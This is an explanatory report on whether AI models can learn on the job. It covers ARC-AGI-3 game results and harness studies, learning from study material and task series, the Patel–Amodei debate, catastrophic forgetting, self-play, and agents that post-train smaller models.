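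OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of the model, describes ARC-AGI-3 as "saturated", meaning that it is now too easy to show differences between better systems. The foundation agrees that Astra meets the standard, but does not call it AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. Mike Knoop, its other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". That is consistent with the foundation's definition of AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, because the games cover very few of those skills.

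### How earlier models failed and what Astra wrote down

The foundation records every move, which makes it possible to see how a model went wrong. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it used AI tools to compare 160 recorded games with the correct strategies, and people then checked the findings. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Three kinds of failure were common:

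- **Noticing an effect without finding the rule.** In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth move that a key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.
- **Mistaking the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.
- **Winning a level for the wrong reason.** Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered.

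Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several but did not commit to it.

The mistake with Breakout resembles that of the imagined tax system, which kept returning to the old categories. However, these models played with the harness that deletes private reasoning, so memory loss may have caused some of their failures. A model that no longer has its reasons for rejecting an idea is likely to try it again.

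Astra, by contrast, wrote its notes in a compact notation that it invented for each game. The notation recorded where objects were, what the controls did and which moves should come next. In a game about adjusting the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one of its plans reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. The foundation had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and more condensed. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra in July and written equations for reflections.

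In a separate experiment, the foundation let Astra write and run computer code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its own predictions with what happened on the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so comparing Astra's results with theirs would be unfair, but the experiment does show a system correcting its understanding of a game as new features appear.

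Notes and programs like these are evidence that Astra represented the rules of a game in some usable form, but it may have practised something similar before. OpenAI finished Astra months after the public games appeared, and outsiders can't check how many games of this kind its training included.

### Perception, memory and planning

Several papers from 2026 try to find out what holds models back in these games. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, argues that the main obstacle is perception. The official harness gives a model each frame as a list of 4,096 numbers, and a wall that is easy to see in a picture is hard to find in that list.

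Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in different forms. When the level was given as numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves and failed. When it was given as a picture, the model needed 12 to 24 moves, or six if it could also write code. This was a single trial on one level, far too little to establish a general cause. Banwait also built a program that converts each frame into a list of objects, measured facts and guesses about what the objects do. The resulting system, which used an openly available model on a single graphics processor, scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, compared with 1.21 for an earlier prize-winner. The system had other new parts, so the increase can't all be due to perception.

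Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, give better evidence because they added one feature at a time. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games:

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, frames as numbers | 13.33 |
| Frames as pictures | 47.32 |
| More moves and time allowed | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82 |
| Two files for notes | 70.05 |
| Every past frame stored, and available to inspect | 94.10 |
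| Exact colour values on request | 99.00 |

Perception can't be a fixed limit on what the model can work out, because when Han and colleagues kept the complete harness and switched from pictures back to numbers, the model did about as well. Pictures did bring the largest single gain, 34 points, which seems to support Banwait. But part of that gain may have come from memory, because a picture takes up less than a tenth as much of the context as the same frame in numbers, so the model can retain more of the game.

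The foundation had reached a similar conclusion at the launch. It argued that neither perception nor the format was the limiting factor, because a model with a hand-made strategy could solve some games from the numbers alone.

Zeng and colleagues studied planning with a harness called Schema, which has the model write its theory of a game as a program that predicts the result of each move. The model checks the program against every move so far, uses it to search for a good plan, and stops as soon as a prediction fails. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in an ordinary coding harness.

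They then removed parts of Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full system scored 72.9%. It scored 59.2% without the planning tools and 58.8% with a theory in prose instead of code. Removing the check during play lowered the score most, to 52.4%. In ls20, for example, a model without this check assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, carried on for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

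Stronger models seem to need less of this help. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four sets of instructions for the same coding system. Some required the model to maintain a working program of the game, while one required only a description in words. Moving to a better model or a higher effort setting often changed the score more than changing the instructions did. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every public level under the instructions that required only a description, in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. It could still run short pieces of code under those instructions.

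The most consistent finding is that models do much better when they can retrieve what they saw and thought earlier. On this evidence, neither perception nor planning is the general limit. Two other harnesses that don't focus on vision fit the same pattern. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 85.1% with a harness that combines memory with a program of each game. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5, which scored below 1% officially, reached 58.12% on the public games. The models evidently had abilities that did not show in the first official scores.

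### From games to professions

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that AI could reliably automate a task provided that its training covered the relevant knowledge and the task gave feedback that a computer could verify. They thought human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge in this way. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test whether AI could adapt to tasks its training had not covered.

Astra's results count against the idea that current systems can't adapt to anything unfamiliar, unless its training included many games very similar to these. But the games do meet the condition about feedback, because a level ends when the player has won and every move has an immediate, visible effect. This immediate feedback, together with rules that never change at random, also satisfies both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition. A tax adviser gets some of her feedback much later,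 and she can't restart a client's case to try again.

The games also require much less learning than a specialist field. A typical human attempt at a game lasts a few minutes, while a family doctor trains for more than 20,000 hours. The designers removed everything that requires knowledge, including language. This makes the test fairer, but it also removes the graduate's main way of learning a specialism, reading what other people have found out. A system could be excellent at discovering rules by experiment and poor at applying a 900-page code, or the other way round.

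The benchmark barely tests retention. A player has to remember the first levels of a game until the last one, and the replays of Opus 4.7 show that this can be difficult, but the benchmark doesn't test the player on the same game again after a delay.

Some newer tests go slightly beyond these limits. Zeng and colleagues also tried DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. With a basic harness at maximum effort, Astra won 19 of its 21 public games, which suggests that its ability isn't confined to ARC's coloured grids. In MazeBench, a system has to accumulate knowledge over tens of thousands of moves. Astra with Schema collected about as many gems as the median of the 50 best human players. Both tests are still closed worlds with definite rules, and the MazeBench result depends on Schema, a harness built to discover such rules.

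Scores on other tests give a further reason for caution, because the large gain in learning games from Sol to Astra did not come with equally large gains everywhere. The official ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI reports a rise from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, while the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose only from 60.9 to 61.2. However, these other tests mostly measure what a model can already do, so they can't show whether Astra would learn a profession faster than Sol if someone taught it one.

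The foundation argues that the games are relevant to work because agents will meet unfamiliar websites, internal tools and procedures that nobody has described to them, and it expects them to fail there in the same ways as in the games. That is plausible for part of a profession. A new tax adviser has to find out how the office software behaves, and she should abandon a theory when the evidence contradicts it. Because the games test only that part, low scores were more informative about professions than high ones are. A system that can't learn a seven-minute game without instructions would probably struggle as a trainee, and in March that was a serious argument against every leading model. Astra's scores remove that argument, but they don't show whether it could master a large body of written rules and still apply them months later.

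## Experiments in which a model learns a field from study material

A graduate learns many of the rules of a specialist field by reading, but the games in ARC-AGI-3 leave reading out. In other experiments, researchers have given models the grammar of a little-known language, the laws of invented countries, or a series of related assignments with feedback. The models' weights stay fixed in these experiments, so a model can keep what it learns only in its context or in files saved by its harness.

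### Four ways to study with fixed weights

The simplest method is to put the study material, such as the new tax code, into the context, where the model can consult all of it until the session ends.

With *retrieval*, the harness stores the documents, searches them, and copies only the passages that look relevant into the context. The store can be much larger than the context, but passages the search misses never reach the model. If a client's letter doesn't mention that she works from home, a search based on that letter may not find the passage on relief for home offices.

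A model can also keep notes, such as a reminder that the tax office requires dated receipts for travel claims. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes two such systems. Reflexion stores comments on earlier attempts and uses them to improve later ones, and ExpeL extracts lessons from successes and failures. As notes accumulate, some go out of date or contradict each other, and a large collection is hard to check.

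Finally, a harness can store reusable procedures, which developers often call *skills*. A skill might list the steps for matching a client's invoices with her bank statements, or contain a program that does the matching.

| Method | What remains after the session | What the model loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text in context | Nothing, unless someone supplies the text again | The text and all its own conclusions | Processing the whole text again |
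| Retrieval | The documents | Its conclusions from them | Building and searching the store |
| Notes | Whatever it wrote down | Details and reasons that it left out | Writing, checking and updating the notes |
| Stored procedures | The steps | The cases behind the steps | Writing and testing procedures, and errors when one doesn't fit |

The computation needed for rereading can grow quickly. Suppose each tax return adds 10,000 tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes) to the history. After 100 returns, the history contains a million tokens, but a model that rereads all of it before each new return will have processed about 50 million. Developers can reduce this computation by saving and reusing the results of processing text that has not changed.

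### How many textbooks fit in a million tokens

Some models have a context of about a million tokens, enough for no more than seven books the length of a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, counted about 99,600 words and punctuation marks in the grammar. The book didn't fit in Llama 3.1's 128,000-token context.

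Many textbooks have more words on a page. English prose takes roughly four tokens for every three words, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or three 500-page textbooks with 500 words a page. A million tokens can therefore probably hold three to seven textbooks, or fewer if the model needs some of that space for its own work.

A person who reads 250 words a minute takes 50 hours to read 750,000 words. The Primary Care Coalition's estimate for a family doctor includes 3,000 hours of private study. Students spend much of that time rereading and practising, but the comparison suggests that a model would need more than one full context to study medicine.

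### Kalamang from one grammar book

*Machine Translation from One Book*, by Tanzer and colleagues, is the best-known test of learning from a book. They gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 400 pairs of sentences, and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. Their results suggested that a model with a long enough context could learn to translate a language absent from its training.

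The original test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each. Aycock and colleagues also call the human comparison somewhat flawed, because the person who had studied the book might have kept learning from the test sentences. When Google's Gemini team later used the test, they asked the same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, to rate their own translations as well as the models'.

To find out which parts of the book helped, Aycock and colleagues separated its example sentences and word pairs from its grammatical explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, measure how closely a translation matches a reference translation in its words and sequences of letters:

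| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |

When the examples came with a word-by-word grammatical analysis, the score for translating into Kalamang rose to 33.7, which is 0.7 below the score with the whole book. The explanations make up about four-fifths of the book, but they added almost nothing to the score once the model had these examples.

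This result is limited evidence about whether a machine could learn tax law by studying a tax code, though learning tax law does depend heavily on explanations. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an inexpensive model from 2024, and the book describes Kalamang for linguists rather than teaching it to learners. Translation also depends on vocabulary, which the examples supply. In a test of grammar itself, the model had to choose between a real sentence and one with its words rearranged. It did up to 8% better with a standardised list of grammatical features than with the whole book, so it could use some grammatical knowledge in a more convenient form.

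*Cartridges* (2025) uses the Kalamang materials to test a method in which a model studies a long document in advance and stores a compact version, so that it doesn't have to process the whole document for every question.

### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

Legal tasks are closer to a profession than translation is. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of study material with 1,899 tasks. Some experts invented a country's whole legal system, including its precedents. Others altered real material or used obscure or very recent documents. The study material averages 10,400 tokens, so fitting it in the context was not a problem.

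Ten models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the study material, a model solved less than 1%, so the successes almost certainly did not come from pre-training alone.

These scores are low partly because of the marking rule. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer that fails any of them counts as unsolved. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve about 24% of the tasks. Judging how far the models are from a graduate would require people's scores under the same rule. GPT-5.1 also did the marking. Human checkers agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample of 100 answers, but even a few wrong verdicts matter when the scores are this low.

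In the legal tasks, models were better at finding and applying explicit provisions than at giving legal advice, which requires deciding which facts are relevant and weighing evidence. This difference matters for tax. All the models solved more than 29% of the tasks with explicit provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. For Qwen 3 Max, the gap between the two kinds of task was more than 25 percentage points. The hardest tasks required working out a rule from data or a simulation, and the models solved an average of 11.8% of them.

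GPT-5.1 ignored something in the material in 55% of its failed answers and misapplied something in 62% (many had both errors). In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery of hazardous goods, using a command to override the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly found no such command in the manual. But its alternative plan left out the required request for airspace and didn't specify which drone to use or where to send it.

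The scores also fell as the inputs grew longer. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 percentage points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. So even if textbooks fit in a million-token context, the model may still find them hard to use.

Organising the study material differently has not helped much so far. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested 12 methods on CL-bench and found limited gains over supplying the full text. It also traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the study material, so the models had usually received the information they needed.

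The ten models in the original test are from 2025. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026, so 23.7% is a poor guide to what the newest models could do on CL-bench.

### Learning over a series of tasks

Trainees also learn from having their work corrected, which CL-bench hardly tests. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to CL-bench, measures how much experience of earlier tasks helps a model with later ones. It has six series of tasks, including disease forecasting, poker and programming. Two or three experts reviewed each series.

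In one series, a system answers 40 questions about a database whose tables and columns have obscure names, and it gets a larger reward for using fewer searches. If it remembers what the names mean, it can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so it has to discard some of what it has learned.

To separate learning from existing ability, Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its memory of earlier tasks and once without. They then calculated

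gain = (m − s) / (max − s)

where m is the average score with memory, s the average score without it, and max the highest possible score. If a system saves 20% of its searches without memory and 50% with it, and the maximum is 100%, its gain is 30/80, or 37.5%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, had a gain of 25.4%. The results for a single model, GPT-5.4, allow a comparison of different kinds of memory:

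| Memory method for GPT-5.4 | Gain | Average cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of the ten most relevant memories (Mem0) | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in context | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| History with automatic summaries (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| A growing collection of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. Most of their results support this, but retrieval did as well as plain context with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error are wide.

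Many systems reached a wrong conclusion early and kept it after feedback disproved it. In the series on disease studies, no system learned much. Chance correlations seemed to mislead them, although the experts had judged the underlying pattern learnable.

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used material closer to professional study, with 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, healthcare and finance. After each task, the model received feedback and could write or revise skills. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, the model did better when it worked through the tasks in order than when it started afresh each time.

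Guan and colleagues tested two models in law, finance and healthcare and found that keeping skills as well as the history added almost nothing to the average score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models averaged 0.47 without experience, 0.57 with the history and feedback in context, and 0.57 with the skills as well. Skills did help with repeated procedures and with tasks that required a precise form of output. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models in the main test, wrote more skills than a stronger model but reused them less.

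These gains may overstate how much the models learned about each field. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions that required an exact answer rose from 0.32 to 0.86. Some of that increase could come from learning how answers had to be written to be marked correct, rather than from learning medicine.

Memory can also make results worse. *XferAgent* (2026) tested ways of passing experience from one agent to another, as Patel imagined copies of a learner doing. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 48.2% of 301 general research questions correctly without memory and 52.2% with the new method, but all the competing memory methods scored below 48.2%. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with a system, built into IBM's products, that extracts one to three short lessons from each piece of past work. The right number of lessons to show depended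 on the model, and one lesson made results worse even though many past cases supported it.

### A professional exam in five stages

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closest to the work of a trainee professional. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a team of chip designers uses an old version of a processor design. The system first lists the repairs that later versions contain, then diagnoses a fault, adapts the repairs to the old design, prepares them for a security review, and writes notices for customers.

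A system must pass each assignment to receive the next, and assignments it doesn't reach count as failed. The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of assignments with one attempt at each. It passed 47.7% when it could revise a failed attempt after feedback, and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

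With feedback, Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 86% of tasks and all five in 23%. Much of this fall comes from the rule that one failure ends the task, so it isn't clear evidence that the model failed to build on experience. Opus 5 passed the second assignment in 66% of the tasks where it had passed the first. Its pass rates on the third, fourth and fifth, again counting only the tasks that reached them, were 69%, 85% and 70%, so it did no worse on these than on the second. These rates don't prove that it learned, because the tasks it failed early may have been harder.

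The improvement after feedback is also hard to interpret, because a second attempt might have helped even without feedback. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that measuring the effect of experience would require a separate run in which the harness forgets everything before each task. Asawa and colleagues made that kind of comparison, as did Guan and colleagues.

An AI grader marks each assignment on about 27 criteria, and an error on any of them can change the result. It agreed with human markers on 96.9% of individual criteria. If its errors were spread evenly, more than half of submissions would have at least one marking error, so some failures may be the grader's mistakes.

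The harness matters here too. Averaged over the same six models, one harness passed 28.2% of assignments with feedback and another 16.8%.

### Telling knowledge, look-up and learning apart

A model may score well after study because it already knew the field, because it looked up the answers in the material, or because it learned something it can apply to new cases. *CLBench-V* (2026) draws a related distinction among tasks that involve finding evidence in the material, applying new information, and learning new knowledge. For the new tax code, an examiner could tell the three explanations apart by adding an unwritten rule.

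Suppose the tax code grants relief for "necessary" training courses without defining the word. In practice, the tax office accepts a course if the client's employer asked for it in writing, and refuses it otherwise. This rule isn't written down anywhere, but a careful trainee could infer it from 40 corrected returns.

The examiner tests the same model in three conditions: without the code, with the code, and with the code plus the 40 corrected returns. Every test uses new clients. Some questions depend on sections that differ from the old law, and others on the unwritten rule. The three explanations predict different results:

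| Condition | If it already knew the field | If it only looks things up | If it learns from cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | Good on both kinds of question | Poor on both | Poor on both |
| Code only | Good on both | Good on written rules, poor on the unwritten one | Good on written rules, poor on the unwritten one |
| Code and 40 returns | Good on both | Still poor on the unwritten rule | Good on both |

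A real system will probably show a mix of these patterns. It might know much of the code from similar laws elsewhere, look up the rest, and learn only the simplest unwritten rules.

The new clients must differ enough from the 40 old ones that the model can't simply copy the answer from a stored return. If an old case involved a software course and a letter from the employer requesting it, the examiner could present a language course requested by email. Someone who has understood the rule will treat the two cases alike.

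The examiner could then test whether the model can drop what it has learned by announcing that the tax office now accepts only courses that lead to a qualification. A model that still asks for the employer's letter has the same problem as the systems in Asawa and colleagues' tests that held on to early beliefs.

The examiner should also record at which stage of the work the model improves. A tax model that starts with a better draft but finishes with the same errors saves its supervisor little work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research tasks and separately measures how experience changes their starting point, what they try next, and the final result.

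These experiments can show how a model compares with a graduate only if people take the same test. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports human results alongside those of eleven models in unfamiliar environments.

### Patel's argument that models do not improve on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, thinks models' inability to learn on the job is the main reason companies can't use them as employees. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he described spending more than 100 hours on tools to rewrite transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at this work. His main complaint was that they stayed at that level, while his human editors noticed small things for themselves and became extremely good.

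He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions alone. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries the same piece. No student learns to play, however good the notes become.

Patel accepts that models improve within a session. After he rewrites a few bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's next suggestions are better, but by the next session it has lost what it learned about his preferences. He doubts that summaries of a session can preserve this. For example, Claude Code sometimes reversed an improvement to his software because its summary had left out the reason for the change.

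He made one forecast about performance and another about learning. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. He gave 2032 as the date for an AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel also pointed out that AI companies pay for specially built environments in which models practise using web browsers and spreadsheets. He thinks this would be pointless if the companies expected models to pick up such skills at work. One possible reply is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Patel agrees about browsers, but says that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company. A biologist, for example, has to recognise a certain type of cell on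 slides prepared in her own laboratory's way, and no one will build a training programme for each such task.

### The reply that contexts and notes may be enough

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, responded to this argument in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He agreed that models need far more training data than people do, but said that once trained, they are very good at learning within a context of a million tokens. He also said that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the computing needed to run models. He thinks that broad training combined with long contexts may remove the need for a separate solution to continual learning.

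A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggested that, with enough varied practice, a model might learn to enter a new situation, work out what to do and keep notes in files. The commenter also suggested that tens of thousands of copies of a model could together master a job faster than a person, even if they needed 1,000 times as much data, because they could share the work of collecting it. This would work only for jobs that provide enough cases to learn from.

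Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed a different part of Patel's essay in a comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast page. Patel had said that reinforcement learning is nothing like the deliberate way people learn. Greenblatt thinks that people mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, which is similar to reinforcement learning. He thinks models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree. He also argued that something other than an inability to learn on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks. His proposal involves changing the weights, so the experiments with fixed weights can't test it.

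Those experiments count against Patel's claim that users are "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box". Models with access to their history improved over a series of tasks in law, finance and healthcare, and Sonnet 4.6 achieved about a quarter of the improvement possible for it on *Continual Learning Bench*. Patel's saxophone students are also a poor comparison for a model that can consult every earlier attempt and correction, because each student receives only a page of instructions.

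His doubts about summaries have more support. On *Continual Learning Bench*, a notepad gave smaller gains than the full history for GPT-5.4 (7.8% against 20.1%) and Sonnet 4.6 (18.2% against 25.4%). But summaries don't always lose what matters. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness that condensed older material, although a game is much shorter than a job. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was also better than any other system at carrying useful knowledge over when a task's conditions changed.

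Amodei's position fits the finding that keeping the full history works about as well as anything else. But the gains were moderate, and the models in CL-bench had trouble using even short study materials reliably. Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If that is the underlying problem, a longer context would let a model read more without helping it apply what it reads.

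The series of tasks in these experiments are also short compared with a traineeship. The longest that Asawa and colleagues describe in *Continual Learning Bench* has 90 radio scans. At 10,000 tokens per return, 100 tax returns would fill a million-token context and leave no room for the tax code. A model that had done several hundred returns would therefore have to rely on retrieval, notes or stored procedures for most of its experience, and how well these work varies between models.

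## Experiments in which a model trains itself

A model that keeps what it learns in notes has to reread them for every new case, and the record of several hundred tax returns would not fit in its context. The alternative is to change its weights, so that what it learns in March still affects its work in June without a note. Developers change a model's weights whenever they train it, and researchers have begun to test how much of this training a model can do itself and what it loses in the process.

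### What an update does to old skills

Training consists of many small corrections called *gradient updates*. The model makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error and moves the weight a little in that direction. *Fine-tuning* applies the same process to a finished model, using a narrower set of examples.

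The calculation is based only on the current training examples, so it can damage skills that those examples don't use. For example, a tiny hypothetical model estimates how many hours a case will take by adding a shared weight, which applies to every case, to a weight for the type of case. It has already learned that an insurance claim takes 10 hours, with a shared weight of 6 and an insurance weight of 4, but its tax weight is still 0.

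Developers now train it on tax returns alone, each of which takes two hours. Its first estimate is 6, which is 4 too high. Each update lowers the shared weight and the tax weight by a quarter of the error:

| Updates on tax returns | Shared weight | Insurance weight | Tax weight | Estimate for tax (correct: 2) | Estimate for insurance (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
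| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4 | −1.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Many | 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 8 |

The model has learned tax, but it now underestimates every insurance claim by two hours, even though nothing about insurance has changed. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens here because the two skills share a weight, and in a language model many skills share the same weights.

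The loss was avoidable in this case. With a shared weight of 6 and a tax weight of −4, both estimates would be exact, but training on tax returns alone does not favour those values. If the developers had mixed in some insurance claims, the errors on insurance would have pushed the weights towards values that work for both tasks. This remedy, called *replay*, requires someone to keep the old examples and pay to train on them again. An accountancy firm training a model on its own cases would not normally have the developer's original data.

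Another remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, which is called *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*. Removing the added weights restores the old model exactly, but while they are in use they can still interfere with old skills.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long series of tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost *plasticity*, the ability to learn from new examples, until they learned no better than a shallow network, which has very few layers. This happened with ImageNet photographs and with reinforcement learning, across many variations of the network and training method.

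They proposed a fix called *continual backpropagation*. During training, the algorithm repeatedly finds the units that contribute least and resets a small fraction of them to random starting values. The network therefore always has some fresh units to learn with and keeps the useful ones.

These experiments show that an examiner should look for two kinds of damage when a model learns one field after another. A model that has learned tax and then insurance might have forgotten tax, or it might have needed far more insurance cases than if it had studied insurance first. The experiments did not use language models, so they don't show how many professions a language model could study in turn before its learning slowed.

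### Self-play and self-set problems

A system that teaches itself by changing its weights has to repeat four steps:

1. Set a problem.
2. Attempt it.
3. Check the attempt.
4. Update the weights so that successful attempts become more likely.

Board games were the first great success of this loop. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts how DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016, about ten years earlier than experts had expected. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

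In AlphaZero, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program looks ahead from those suggestions and usually finds a better move. At the end of the game, the rules determine who won. The training algorithm then adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to what the search found and its estimates come closer to the actual result. Because the network plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

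AlphaZero still relied heavily on people, who wrote the rules of each game into the program. These rules let the program score every game correctly with almost no computation. AlphaZero also had to learn each game separately, so it is a poor model for a graduate, who brings one general education to whatever she studies.

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, applies the loop to a language model. The model writes a short computer program and an input for it, and a Python interpreter runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, work out an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples, and the interpreter checks its answer.

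The model also has to learn to set useful problems. It earns nothing for setting a problem that it never solves. For other problems, the reward for setting them is

1 − (the share of attempts that succeed)

The reward is 0.75 if two attempts in eight succeed and 0 if all eight do. The formula therefore gives higher rewards for problems at the edge of what the model can do.

Zhao and colleagues reported that training improved the model's results on standard tests of coding and mathematics, although it had practised only on code. They gave it no human-written practice problems, but they started with a model pre-trained on human text, and they chose the three kinds of puzzle, the reward and the interpreter. Tests of code and mathematics also can't measure whether the model got worse at writing letters or reading contracts.

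### A model that writes its own training data

Absolute Zero generates practice in a skill, but a graduate also has to absorb material that other people wrote. SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025) is closer to doing this. *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAL as learning to generate both fine-tuning data and instructions for the update.

In the experiment most like private study, the model reads a passage and writes down statements that follow from it, much as a student restates a chapter in their own words. A training program fine-tunes the model on these statements, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of statement that led to good answers. The model's answers improved as it learned to write better statements.

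People chose the passages and supplied the questions with their correct answers. Without those answers, the system could not have learned which notes were worth writing. Zweiger and colleagues also found that when the model made one update after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier passages. This would be a serious fault in a tax adviser, because studying the chapter on pensions could weaken her grasp of the one on property.

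### Agents that train another model

In more recent experiments, a leading model acts as the engineer and trains a smaller one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a small base model (one that has only been pre-trained), a target test, internet access, and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. The agent must find or write training data, choose a method and submit a trained model. It gets no starter code or human help, and it may not train on the test questions.

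For example, in one run Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B at HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The base model got none of the first 20 problems right. Opus 4.5 wrote a filter to keep test questions out of the training data and started training on about 203,000 examples, but training was too slow and timed out. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples and added a missing configuration file, and Gemma scored 28.7%. A last round of training with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took over nine hours and cost $4.62 in Opus 4.5 usage fees.

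Scores have risen fast since then, although the benchmark has changed along the way. The table compares each agent with the untrained base models and with the official *instruct* models, the versions that the base models' own developers trained and released. The last column gives the share of the distance between the two that the agent covered:

| Version | Agent | Score | Base models | Official models | Share of gap closed |
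|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 7.5 | 51.1 | 36% |
| Version 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | 7.5 | 51.1 | 60% |
| Version 1.2, one base model | Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.7 | 15.5 | 61.2 | 83% |

The best score in the ICML conference version of *PostTrainBench* is 27.9%, between the first two scores. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the results for version 1.1 in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, and Zheng and colleagues report those for version 1.2. Version 1.2 has six target tests instead of seven, and Zheng and colleagues report results for only one base model, Qwen3-4B, instead of four. The raw scores are therefore not comparable, and the shares are only roughly comparable.

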